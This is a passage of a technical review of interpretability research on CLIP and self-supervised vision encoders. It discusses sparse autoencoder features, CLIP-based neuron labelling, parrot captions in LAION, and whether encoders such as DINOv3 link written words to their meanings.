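$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

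This estimates how far the score would fall if the feature were zero. The team checked the estimate by deleting features in order of estimated influence, and the scores fell faster than with any other ordering they tried.

Researchers trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on the last layer of four CLIP transformers. In the ViT-L/14, 17,455 features fired often enough to analyse, but for most of these, the images that activated the feature most strongly did not look much alike. Features that fired more strongly tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.75), so examples chosen from the strongest features make the full set look more interpretable than it is.

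To find mistakes, the team first measured how much each feature normally contributes to a category such as "crane", using training images of that category. They then looked for images outside the category that CLIP matched to its name with high confidence, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. Manual inspection of these cases turned up over 220 failures, which fell into four groups:

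- **Ambiguous words:** "crane" matches both the bird and the machine.
- **Compound nouns:** in "Egyptian cat", one part of the name can draw in pictures that have nothing to do with the other.
- **Writing:** text in the image matches the name of the category.
- **Coincidental cues:** the image contains something that often accompanies the category.

The first two kinds of failure reflect the text side of CLIP more than its vision encoder. Simple classifiers trained on the image embeddings handled ambiguous names and writing in images much better than CLIP did with its text labels, though coincidental cues misled them more easily. Longer labels, such as "an image of a crane", helped more with writing than with ambiguity.

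One experiment in the study changed the images to test what a feature means. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, two of the features that most influenced a melanoma classifier seemed to respond to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had been using redness as evidence that a lesion was harmless. Retraining it with random changes along the direction of one such feature reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from about 21 percentage points to about 5.

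### Can the labels be trusted?

With tens of thousands of features, researchers can't name each one by hand, and many automatic methods use CLIP to do it. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) do this in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well each image in a collection matches each word on a list, for example the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Record how strongly the neuron responds to each image.
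3. Choose the word whose scores best fit the neuron's responses.

The method needs no labelled images. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output neurons of ordinary classifiers, whose correct labels are the category names. In a network that classifies scenes, it gave exactly the right name to 58% of the 267 neurons tested, compared with 44% for an older method that relies on images labelled by people. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, they judged the descriptions a good match 65.5% of the time on average. Output neurons are an easy case, however, because training forces each of them to respond to one nameable thing.

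This procedure is partly circular when the network under study is CLIP itself. CLIP tends to match a picture of the word "torch" to the caption "torch", so it may give the same label to a neuron that responds to the written word and one that responds to the object. If CLIP links a group of people to a stereotype, the labels can repeat that link as though it were a neutral description. Dreyer and colleagues used a different CLIP-type model, MobileCLIP, for their labels, but they acknowledge that ambiguous language and coincidental cues may affect that model too.

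The label "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" correctly describes which captions match the head's contribution, because that contribution is a vector that CLIP compares with captions. But the label doesn't establish that the head responds to Seoul. Testing that requires pictures of Seoul and of similar cities, chosen without CLIP's help.

Labels can also be true but too coarse. An older method, for example, gave the label "text" to about a third of the CLIP neurons that Hoang and colleagues examined. A count based on such labels would make all of these neurons seem to detect only writing and would hide what they distinguish.

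### The case against sparse autoencoders, and a reply

By 2026, researchers had identified several ways in which sparse autoencoders fail to give one feature per concept, many of them first seen in language models. *ClasSAE* (2026) collects a number of these. A specific feature can absorb part of a general one, so that a feature for dogs might not fire for huskies because a husky feature fires instead. Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that even training the same autoencoder twice on the same data may yield different concepts. If so, finding a feature for pencils shows that CLIP's activity contains information about pencils, but not that "pencil" is a unit in CLIP itself.

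*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders for a CLIP ViT-B/32 with untrained, random ones. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference was "not always sharp". The comparison relies on inspecting images for selected rare features, so it doesn't estimate how many trained features are better than random.

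Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the measures that researchers use to show that vision features are interpretable, and built an alternative that uses language models. A program captions each part of an image, and a language model uses the captions and activations from five images that strongly activate a feature to propose what the feature means. A language model then uses that explanation to predict the feature's activation on each part of ten new images, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a vague or wrong explanation should score badly.

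The team applied this test to DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer, and supported it with a user study. The standard measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another. This included the purity score from Pach and colleagues, which had matched people's judgements in its own study. One reason may be that the two scores measure different things. Pictures can look alike even if no one can say in words what activates the feature. The new score also depends on the captions, so an explanation will fail if they omit the relevant detail.

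*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) suggests avoiding this problem by testing features on images whose contents are already known. One benchmark it describes uses collages of different objects to check whether each kind of object has a feature that activates when that object is present.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a defence. A concept, such as the direction a face is turned, might be spread over a curved surface instead of lying along one line. An autoencoder would then need several features to cover the surface, and many sets of features would do this equally well, which would explain why the dictionary changes between training runs. Turning up one feature would push the activity off the surface, which would explain why steering often works badly. A feature examined alone might make no sense, because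 only the group describes the concept.

This defence keeps the autoencoder but gives up the idea that each feature is a concept. It also makes OpenAI's second guess about San Francisco plausible again. Places differ gradually in climate, architecture and location, so CLIP might represent the city as a region on a surface that also includes Oakland and Los Angeles. One could test this by photographing a route through California and checking whether the activations change smoothly along it or switch from one feature to the next. If they change smoothly, looking for a single San Francisco unit of any kind would be a mistake.

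## What does training on captions add?

Words about the same topic, such as politics, religion or winter, tend to appear together, so networks that learn from text pick up abstract topics. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* uses this to explain why CLIP's vision encoder has neurons for such topics. CLIP's text encoder should learn topics from the captions, and the image encoder has to produce matching vectors, so either the text encoder loses its topics or the image encoder develops visual versions of them. Researchers often "ground" language models by training them on images or other data, hoping the models will learn more about what words refer to. Goh and colleagues call CLIP's case "inverse grounding" because a vision network gains abstract features through its connection to language.

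They also point to what captions contain. Someone captioning a photograph of a stadium has to recognise the sport and perhaps the players, and a picture of a politician at a microphone is hard to caption without knowing who is speaking.

The team proposed this explanation after the discovery and did not test it by training a second network on the same pictures without captions. They also did not rule out that earlier vision models contain undiscovered multimodal neurons. CLIP learned from different images than those models, and from far more of them, so the captions may not be the only cause.

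### Matching captions or writing them

CLIP's features don't seem to depend on its specific training task, picking the right caption for an image. CLIP's developers gave Goh and colleagues an earlier version that learned to generate an image's text word by word. Goh and colleagues say its features "seem pretty similar" to CLIP's, but they give no examples or counts.

Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, compared the two kinds of training on equal terms. All their models learned from the same billion image–text pairs and used about the same amount of computation. The contrastive models had a loss like CLIP's. In the captioning models, a decoder wrote the text from the vision encoder's output, with this loss:

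$$L_{\text{caption}}=-\sum_k \log p(t_k\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{k-1},I)$$

Here $t_k$ is the k-th word or word fragment in the caption of image I. The team then froze each vision encoder and trained a new decoder on top of it. The decoder correctly answered 62.2% of questions about text in images with the captioning encoder, compared with 56.5% with the contrastive encoder. On ImageNet, the captioning encoder scored slightly lower, at 80.2% against 81.4%.

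One likely reason for the better reading is that a decoder needs every letter of a sign to write a caption that quotes it, whereas a contrastive model needs only enough letters to rule out the other captions in the batch.

Writing captions also rewards attention to word order, because each word has to come in the right place. The captioning models did very well on tests that swap objects and attributes, including the one on which Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP did only slightly better than chance. But these tests use the decoder as well as the vision encoder, and the decoder may reject some captions only because they sound odd.

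*OpenVision 2* (2025) likewise reports that encoders trained only for caption writing are often preferable to contrastive ones. If CLIP's abstract units come from training on captions, the cause is probably the language itself rather than the contrastive loss.

### Which images an encoder learns to treat as alike

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) offers a more exact way to think about inverse grounding by comparing CLIP with SimCLR, which learns from images alone. The two methods use nearly the same loss, but SimCLR learns to match cropped, flipped, blurred or recoloured copies of the same photograph, while CLIP learns to match a photograph with its caption.

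Each method trains the encoder to ignore differences between the members of a matching pair. Cropping or recolouring cannot turn a photograph of a car crash into a cartoon of one, but the same caption can describe both. Training on captions therefore favours similar representations of the two pictures, while SimCLR's training does not.

To test how much captions help, Santurkar and colleagues trained SimCLR and CLIP on COCO, a set of about 120,000 images with five human-written captions each. They used the same image encoder and image alterations for both methods, then tested the encoders on 12 other datasets. SimCLR averaged 56.0%, and CLIP averaged 57.5% with one fixed caption per image. Choosing one of the five captions at random each time an image was used raised CLIP's average to 61.3%.

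Captions did not always help. With 100,000 images from either of two web collections, CLIP did worse than SimCLR. It did better only above roughly 200,000 images in one collection and 500,000 in the other, whose captions were unedited titles from the photo-sharing site Flickr. SimCLR did not catch up when trained on more images.

The wording of the captions explains part of this. People who post photographs rarely describe what is visible in them, whereas COCO's annotators were told to. Santurkar and colleagues estimate that one COCO image-caption pair is worth about five Flickr pairs. They also wrote artificial captions for COCO from its object labels. CLIP averaged 59.2% when these captions named every object in consistent terms, and 56.6% when they left out objects and varied the terms.

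These experiments used at most two million images and tested how well the encoders recognise objects, scenes and textures. The results support the idea that captions change what an encoder treats as alike, but the team did not look for abstract units.

### Captions that repeat the writing in the picture

Captions can also teach an encoder to read text in images, through a simpler process than inverse grounding, which concerns meaning. When a caption quotes the title on a book cover, the encoder can match the caption to the image by recognising the letters.

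Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common this is in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. They ran a text-recognition program on every image and found writing in 54.6% of them. For each pair, they then calculated the share of the caption's words that also appear in the image:

$$\text{CoTR}=\frac{|C\cap O|}{|C|}$$

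C is the set of words in the caption, and O is the set of words that the program found in the image. Lin and colleagues call a caption a "parrot caption" if C and O have at least one word in common. By their counts, 61% of the images with writing have such a caption, which is a third of the whole collection. In their introduction, they say that over 90% of captions repeat a word, but these counts do not support that figure. About 15% of all caption words also appear in the image. The paper's headline figure of 30% includes near matches, since the program sometimes misspells what it reads.

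LAION may contain more parrot captions than other collections because its creators used OpenAI's CLIP, which could already read, to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. When Lin and colleagues erased the writing from images, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas of the same kind at positions taken from other images lowered it only to 0.326. The filter therefore favours images whose captions repeat their writing. In CC12M, a collection built without CLIP, 37% of images contain writing and only 6% of caption words appear in the image. OpenAI has not released CLIP's own training data, so outsiders cannot run the same count on it.

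To find out what models learn from parrot captions, the team trained new CLIP and BLIP models on subsets of three million image-caption pairs. Like CLIP, BLIP learns from captioned images, but it can answer questions after further training. The table shows CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, then BLIP's accuracy on questions that require reading (TextVQA) and on general questions about photographs (VQAv2).

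| Training subset | CLIP: ImageNet | BLIP: reading | BLIP: general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 20.4% | 15.4% | 71.1% |
| Images without writing | 22.8% | 13.7% | 71.2% |
| Images with writing | 7.1% | 19.1% | 68.9% |
| Images with writing, none of it in the caption | 19.3% | 14.0% | 71.1% |
| Images with writing, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 3.1% | 19.3% | 67.4% |
| Images with writing, all caption words repeated | 1.2% | 18.5% | 66.2% |

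In the most informative subset, every image contains writing but no caption repeats it. BLIP learned to read hardly any better from these images than from images without writing. The improvement came only with captions that repeated the writing. However, captions repeat large writing more often than small writing, so the writing in this subset may have been harder to read.

Parrot captions, which repeat the text visible in an image, taught CLIP almost nothing about objects. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP handles spelling largely separately from what a picture shows. Such repetition can explain the typographic neurons, but not a neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider". To learn that connection, CLIP needs training pictures of spiders and of the written word, both with "spider" in their captions.

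Even then, the connection may be loose. Suppose a photograph of a spider and an image of the word each have a cosine similarity of s with the caption "spider". If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the embeddings of the two images, their similarity to each other is:

$$x_a^{\top}x_b=s^2+r$$

The term r comes from the parts of the two image embeddings that are perpendicular to the caption's embedding. Lin and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.33 between LAION's images and their captions. At that value, the shared caption contributes only about 0.11 to the similarity between the images, and the rest depends on everything else about them. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues found that CLIP matched written captions to typed ones much better than to pictures.

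CLIP can also learn to recognise objects from images that contain little or no writing. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 107 million LAION image-caption pairs, using only images in which their program found no writing and also filtering for image quality and similarity between image and caption. The model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on about four times as many pairs. Its average similarity between an image of a word and the same word given as text was 0.163, about half the 0.317 for OpenAI's model.

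### The same images with and without captions

All of Lin and colleagues' models learned from captions of some kind. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without captions. One encoder was trained with CLIP's method and the other with DINO, the image-only predecessor of DINOv2. Both were vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16), trained on the same 10 million web images for 20 passes, but only the CLIP encoder received the captions.

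The team tested the frozen encoders with linear classifiers. They then substituted each one for LLaVA's usual vision encoder and asked LLaVA multiple-choice questions.

| Test | With captions | Without captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| LLaVA: reading text in images | 47.5% | 40.0% |
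| LLaVA: documents and charts | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| LLaVA: general questions | 46.2% | 46.2% |

The two encoders were about equally good at general object recognition. Captions helped most with cars, possibly because sellers and enthusiasts name the exact model in their captions, and different models can look very similar. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions in general, but the encoder trained on captions did slightly worse on flowers.

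Captions also improved answers to questions about text, but not about documents and charts, even though those usually require reading too. Both encoders learned from images only 224 pixels wide, so small print may have been illegible to them. When the team replaced LLaVA's language model with a stronger one, Qwen2-7B, the advantage on reading shrank from 7.5 percentage points to 3.8, so the size of the benefit depends on the language model as well as the encoder. The team chose the best version of each model using the same questions it reports scores on, so small differences mean little.

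A more direct test used images of single letters and digits. The average similarity between images of different characters was 0.713 for the encoder trained with captions and 0.877 for the one trained without them, so the captioned encoder distinguished characters more clearly. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were nearly equal (0.497 and 0.478). These results do not show that the captioned encoder linked words to their meanings.

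Liu and colleagues also varied how they trained the encoder on captions. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered LLaVA's average score from 41.4% to 40.8%, and using a pretrained language model as the text encoder lowered it to 40.5%. This is further evidence that having captions matters more than how the encoder learns from them.

The main limitation of Liu and colleagues' study is its scale. Twenty passes through 10 million images amount to 200 million training examples, while OpenAI's CLIP had 12.8 billion. In the models that Park and colleagues tracked, the ability to match written captions to typed ones appeared only after about 200 million examples. If the same was true here, training ended just as the encoder was beginning to develop this ability, and the results underestimate what captions can do.

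*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) also suggests that reading takes a lot of training. It measured how often language models predicted the correct digits in answers about images with text. For a model with a pretrained vision encoder, seeing the real image instead of a blank one raised accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9%. Models that had to learn directly from the images, without a pretrained encoder, gained only 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

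More training could also reduce the gap by improving the encoder trained without captions. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the two largest DINOv3 encoders group written words by meaning, even though neither was trained on captions.

### An "accident" feature in CLIP but not in DINOv2

Accuracy scores can't show whether training on captions produces abstract units. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for such units by training sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2. Each autoencoder learned 24,576 features from the patch activations that ImageNet photographs produced in layer 11 of a 12-layer transformer.

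One CLIP feature responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to all of the same pictures. DINOv2 seemed to divide the pictures among features for visual details such as crumpled metal.

Stevens and colleagues found similar differences for countries. A CLIP feature for Brazil responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. One DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures and would have looked like a Brazil feature from those alone, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps.

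The team concludes that captions led CLIP to form abstractions that DINOv2 could not learn from images alone. The examples fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it.

The two encoders learned from different images, as in Ghiasi and colleagues' comparison of CLIP with classifiers. DINOv2 may rarely have seen the cartoons of crashes or pictures of Brazil that it would have needed to connect. Training both autoencoders on ImageNet doesn't solve this, because it only standardises the images used to examine the encoders.

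Stevens and colleagues also started with CLIP features that looked interesting, then searched for equivalents in DINOv2. Some of CLIP's features would probably lack a clear match even in a second CLIP model, since different training runs of an autoencoder can produce different dictionaries. The team chose the autoencoders' settings by inspecting the resulting features, and they don't report how many abstract features each encoder has. They tested the effects of switching off features for properties such as blue feathers and sand, but not for accidents or countries.

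The accident feature may be less abstract than its label. It also responds to damaged metal in general, so a picture of scrap metal might activate it more strongly than a picture of someone slipping on ice.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used one dictionary for several encoders to look for features active in only one of them. Some features active only in SigLIP, which learns from captions, responded both to pictures of a thing and to writing about it. Features active only in DINOv2 responded to depth, perspective and the corners of objects, which makes it less likely that DINOv2 simply has fewer distinctive features. But SigLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so captions may not explain all the differences.

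### Captions or data?

For general object recognition, the data matter more than the use of captions. Liu and colleagues' two encoders scored almost the same on ImageNet, though only one was trained on captions. OpenAI's released CLIP, also trained on captions, scored 79.5%, nearly 14 percentage points above their captioned encoder, most likely because it was trained longer and on a larger dataset.

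Captions account for the better recognition of car models, and probably of bird species, since the images were the same. They also account for at least part of the advantage in reading. But an encoder can't learn to read from images that contain no writing, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it learns little about reading from captions unless they repeat the writing in the image. That finding applies to training on captions, and other kinds of training may lead an encoder to represent text for different reasons.

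It is still unclear whether training on captions adds abstract units. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compared two identical vision transformers, one trained to classify images and the other to support caption writing. Their internal representations differed in ways that classification accuracy did not reveal. This makes it more plausible that captions also produce different units, as Ghiasi and colleagues proposed, but the study didn't identify any.

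Liu and colleagues' two encoders would allow a fairer test than CLIP and DINOv2. Researchers could train several sparse autoencoders on each encoder and have people label the features without knowing which encoder they came from. If features for accidents or countries appeared repeatedly in the encoder trained on captions but not in the other, the choice of images could not explain the difference.

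## Can such units appear without captions?

Until recently, tests suggested that self-supervised encoders don't link written words to meanings. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) studied how vision-language models process writing, using pairs of words that look different but mean the same and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, Wang and Ma also found that the meaning of a word laid over an image didn't affect DINOv2's predictions.

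Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, wrote labels across photographs from ten ImageNet categories. They computed how similar every pair of images was in CLIP and in DINOv2, then subtracted one set of similarities from the other to find groups of images that only one encoder placed together. Images grouped only by CLIP had the same written label, while images grouped only by DINOv2 had the same photographed subject.

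This experiment shows that the picture outweighs the writing in DINOv2 when the two compete. DINOv2 could still respond to the writing, but more weakly. It may also have seen little writing, because it learned from 142 million images that resemble ImageNet's photographs of objects.

### Web images teach encoders to read

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues asked whether self-supervised encoders do worse than CLIP on questions about images because they lack captions or because they learn from different images. They took two billion image–caption pairs from MetaCLIP, an existing dataset built to reproduce CLIP. They trained CLIP models on the pairs and DINOv2-style models, called Web-DINO, on the images alone. Both kinds ranged from one to seven billion parameters. To test an encoder, the team froze it, connected it to the language model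 Llama-3 8B and trained Llama to answer questions about images. Four of the 16 question sets were about text and charts.

Web-DINO's scores on text and charts rose steadily with encoder size, while CLIP's levelled off after about three billion parameters. Training on more images also helped, and after eight billion training examples the largest Web-DINO matched a CLIP model of the same size on these questions. With images 518 pixels wide, it scored 55.1%, compared with 21.2% for DINOv2. Captions gave a clear advantage in reading in Liu and colleagues' smaller comparison, which used 10 million images, so that advantage may shrink with scale.

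Fan and colleagues then used a vision-language model to pick out the images that contained any text (50.3% of the collection) and, separately, those that showed charts, tables or documents (1.3%). They trained a two-billion-parameter Web-DINO on each selection, for two billion examples each time.

| Encoder and training images | Charts (ChartQA) | Text recognition (OCRBench) | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Documents (DocVQA) | Average |
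|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 32.8% | 32.9% | 52.6% | 26.0% | 36.1% |
| Web-DINO, all images | 23.3% | 15.6% | 49.2% | 19.0% | 26.8% |
| Web-DINO, images with text | 31.4% | 27.3% | 51.3% | 23.0% | 33.2% |
| Web-DINO, charts, tables and documents | 47.5% | 29.4% | 52.8% | 32.0% | 40.4% |

The last model saw only about 26 million different images, each about 77 times, but still scored higher on average than CLIP. Its lead comes from charts and documents, which the filter had selected for. CLIP remained ahead on text recognition. The team didn't train a CLIP model on the selected images, so the experiment shows how much the choice of images matters, but captions might still improve the results on those images.

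Lin and colleagues found that models trained with captions learned little about reading unless the captions repeated the writing in the images. Web-DINO was trained without captions. Its training favours any feature that different crops of an image share, and lettering may often be one. MAE, when trained on the same two billion images, did even better than Web-DINO on text and charts but worse on other questions.

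### Image-to-word neurons in the language model

These scores don't show that Web-DINO links words to their meanings. Llama has already learned what words mean from text, so the encoder only has to pass on enough information about the letters.

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for where images turn into words in a system that combined BEIT, a self-supervised encoder, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, converted BEIT's output into input for GPT-J.

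The team first checked whether that layer already translates images into words. For each vector the layer produced, they found the closest words or word fragments in GPT-J's vocabulary. These matched the image no better than the ones closest to random vectors.

The translation happens inside GPT-J. For each image, the team estimated how much every neuron contributed to the first noun in GPT-J's caption, then worked out which words the neuron's output makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in images and made words such as "horses" and "ponies" more likely. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) places such neurons in the "deeper layers", but most of the top-scoring ones were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

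Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off as many random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. The team had ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that same noun, so the result confirms the ranking but doesn't show that each neuron stands for one concept. In 12 object categories, the image areas that activated these neurons matched the object's outline more closely than the areas that activated random neurons, which is better evidence that each neuron stands for one concept.

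The neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues call multimodal belong to the language model and convert images into words, unlike CLIP's, which respond to a subject both in pictures and in writing. The study covers only one system, but it shows that a self-supervised encoder can support good captions even if it has no units for words. Researchers have to test the encoder without a language model to find out whether the encoder itself represents the meanings of written words.

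### How to isolate a written word

Gjølbye and colleagues ran such a test on 14 vision transformers:

- four sizes of DINOv3 (B, L, H and 7B, from smallest to largest)
- the one-billion-parameter Web-DINO
- three sizes of DINOv2 and three of MAE
- small versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2 (CLIP-B and SigLIP2-B), which learned from captions
- an untrained transformer with random weights

They wrote each word on 96 photographs that contained no other text, varying the font, size, colour and position. Each image had a control with the same photograph, in which a scrambled patch of texture replaced the letters. If f is the encoder, $p_{s,w}$ is photograph s with word w on it, and $c_{s,w}$ is its control, two steps give the word's direction, $t_w$:

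$$d_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(p_{s,w})-f(c_{s,w})\big]$$

$$t_w=d_w-\operatorname{mean}_{u\in V}(d_u)$$

The first step removes most of the effect of the photograph and of having something printed on it. The second step subtracts the average over the vocabulary V (1,481 words and names, plus 80 invented words). As in Goh and colleagues' word embeddings, this removes the response that all lettering shares. In the median model, that shared response made up 88% of the squared length of the difference vectors.

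The team then found each word's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. For 60 countries, they checked whether the neighbours included the capital, and for 150 other words, they checked for a synonym and for a word that differs by one letter. They also counted how many of a noun's neighbours belonged to the same category, such as animals or food, and how many of a brand's neighbours came from the same industry.

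Words with related meanings sometimes look alike, so an encoder could do well by comparing shapes. To prevent this, the team removed pairs with a common root and checked that, on average, related words shared hardly more letters than random pairs of the same length. They also sorted the nouns and brands into four groups by spelling, each with equal numbers from every category, so that a word's spelling group gave no clue to its category. The untrained transformer is a further check, because any structure it shows must come from the words' appearance.

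### Two encoders that group words by meaning

In DINOv3-H, the nearest neighbour of "germany" was "berlin", and that of "porsche" was "ferrari". In the largest DINOv2 model, the nearest neighbours for the same words were "meatloaf" and "tadpole". The full results show the same contrast. The last two columns give the average share of a word's ten neighbours that belong to its own category or industry.

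| Encoder | Capital found | Synonym found | One-letter neighbour found | Nouns | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 0% | 0% | 65% | 19% | 18% |
| DINOv3-L | 12% | 1% | 82% | 22% | 24% |
| DINOv3-H | 60% | 6% | 61% | 27% | 35% |
| DINOv3-7B | 60% | 10% | 62% | 31% | 33% |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0% | 1% | 55% | 19% | 17% |
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 0% | 1% | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| CLIP-B | 55% | 20% | 85% | 30% | 34% |
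| SigLIP2-B | 18% | 6% | 95% | 32% | 30% |
| Untrained transformer | 2% | 1% | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, given typed words | 97% | 74% | 24% | 71% | 74% |

The two largest DINOv3 models did about as well as CLIP-B on capitals, nouns and brands. On capitals, the difference was only 36 countries against 33. Searching for the country from its capital lowered the DINOv3 models' scores and raised CLIP-B's, so the ranking depends on the direction of the search.

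DINOv3-L had a weaker version of the same structure. The other eight self-supervised models, including MAE, were no better than the untrained transformer at grouping words by meaning. Several were good at finding words that differ by one letter, but so was the untrained transformer, because changing one letter leaves most of the image unchanged.

Spelling also remains a stronger influence than meaning in DINOv3. The synonym was closer than the one-letter neighbour for only 17 of the 150 words in DINOv3-7B and 13 in CLIP-B, compared with 124 in the Qwen3 text encoder in the table. Neither of the large DINOv3 models reliably placed synonyms closer than antonyms. For example, "brave" was not consistently nearer to words like "bold" than to words like "cowardly".

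The step from a country to its capital points in a similar direction for different countries, as it does in word embeddings learned from text. But applying this step to a country did not find its capital any more often than searching near the country itself. The similar directions therefore don't show that the encoder can use the relation "capital of" to work out a country's capital.

### The word "tiger" and pictures of tigers

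Gjølbye and colleagues also tested whether the directions for written words lie close to those for pictures of the things they name. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they averaged the embeddings of about 50 photographs and subtracted the average over all categories. They compared the resulting picture directions with the word directions of 200 category names, without training any mapping between the two.

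In DINOv3-H, the average cosine similarity between a word and the matching pictures was 0.234, almost the same as in CLIP-B (0.237). For more than half of the names, the right category ranked first among the 1,000. It ranked in the top ten for 64.5% of names, compared with 85.5% in CLIP-B, 63.0% in SigLIP2-B and 1% expected by chance.

When Gjølbye and colleagues used only photographs in which a program found no text, DINOv3-H's average similarity hardly changed, at 0.230. Signs and labels in the photographs are therefore unlikely to explain these matches, though they could explain those in the experiment by Materzyńska and colleagues. The encoder connects the written word "tiger" with the appearance of tigers, even though it learned from images without captions.

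DINOv3-7B was much weaker here, with an average similarity of 0.120 and the right category in the top ten for 32.5% of names. The researchers cannot explain the gap, which is surprising because DINOv3-H was trained to imitate DINOv3-7B and the two did about equally well on capitals.

The connection appears only near the end of the network. At the second-to-last depth the team measured, DINOv3-H placed the right category in the top ten for only 5% of names. Capitals also moved close to their countries only in the last layers, while nouns began to group together midway through the network. Wang and Ma likewise found that the vision-language models they studied separated words clearly by meaning only in the final block.

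These results are consistent with the earlier ones for DINOv2, which showed no such connection here either. They also don't show that writing would outweigh the object in DINOv3-H, since averaging over 96 photographs and subtracting a control can reveal a signal that is weak in any single image.

### Where the meaning could come from

DINOv3 learned without captions, but its training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, many of which presumably contain writing. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that the encoder could learn what a written word means from the things and other words that appear with it in a picture.

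This could happen because DINOv3's training rewards similar outputs for different crops of one image. If a zoo's poster shows a tiger above the word "tiger", one crop may contain the animal and another the word, so training could link the two, partly as a caption would. A travel picture with "Germany" and "Berlin" printed on it could link those two words in the same way. No experiment has yet tested this explanation. One could test it by training the same encoder on the same images with the writing erased, or with each piece of writing moved to a randomly chosen image. The second version would still give the encoder practice in reading but would break the link between words and their surroundings.

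One result fits this account. The team split the 150 words in the synonym test into concrete and abstract ones and searched from word to synonym and back, which gave each model 150 searches per group. DINOv3-H found a synonym 14 times for concrete words and 3 times for abstract words, and DINOv3-7B 17 and 5 times. CLIP-B found 15 for concrete words and 17 for abstract ones. Captions use abstract words freely, but pictures seldom show an object that matches one. The counts are small, though, and CLIP-B also learned from different images, so this is only weak evidence that abstract words require captions.

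Size alone can't explain the structure. DINOv3-H has it, while Web-DINO-1B and the largest DINOv2 model don't, even though they have more and wider layers. But the two smaller DINOv3 models have little or none of it, so size may matter once the images and training method are right.

Web-DINO's failure is also less conclusive than it looks. Gjølbye and colleagues tested its smallest version, and Fan and colleagues found that reading improved with more parameters, more training examples and more text in the images. The seven-billion-parameter version and the versions trained on text-rich images would be better tests of whether an encoder can learn what words mean from ordinary web images.

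Further training with captions can still improve DINOv3-H's results. Gjølbye and colleagues trained ten of the self-supervised models further on captioned photographs. They left out photographs with detectable text so that the models couldn't learn to read from captions that quote it. With only four images per word instead of 96, DINOv3-H's success at finding synonyms rose from about 2% to 11%. Spoken captions raised it to 8%. The other nine models hardly changed. Captions may have made existing knowledge easier to detect, or they may have taught DINOv3-H new connections, which it could learn because it already represented words well.

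### Directions, not neurons

The researchers calculate a word direction by averaging many images. They could do this for any word in any encoder, even an untrained one, so a direction for "germany" doesn't mean that the encoder has a unit for Germany. The evidence lies in how the directions are arranged. Gjølbye and colleagues did not look for single neurons, attention heads or sparse features that respond to both the word and its subject, and they did not change any direction to see the effect.

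The study also provides little evidence about ideas such as death or music. Its 200 category names all referred to things a camera can capture, and only the synonym test separates abstract from concrete words. The study doesn't test sentences either. In one experiment, the team showed two written clues together, such as "input" and "sound", which should point to "microphone" rather than "speaker" or "camera". Both clues made a statistically reliable contribution only in CLIP-B. For the large DINOv3 models, the team found no contribution from the broader clue, which is "input" in this example.

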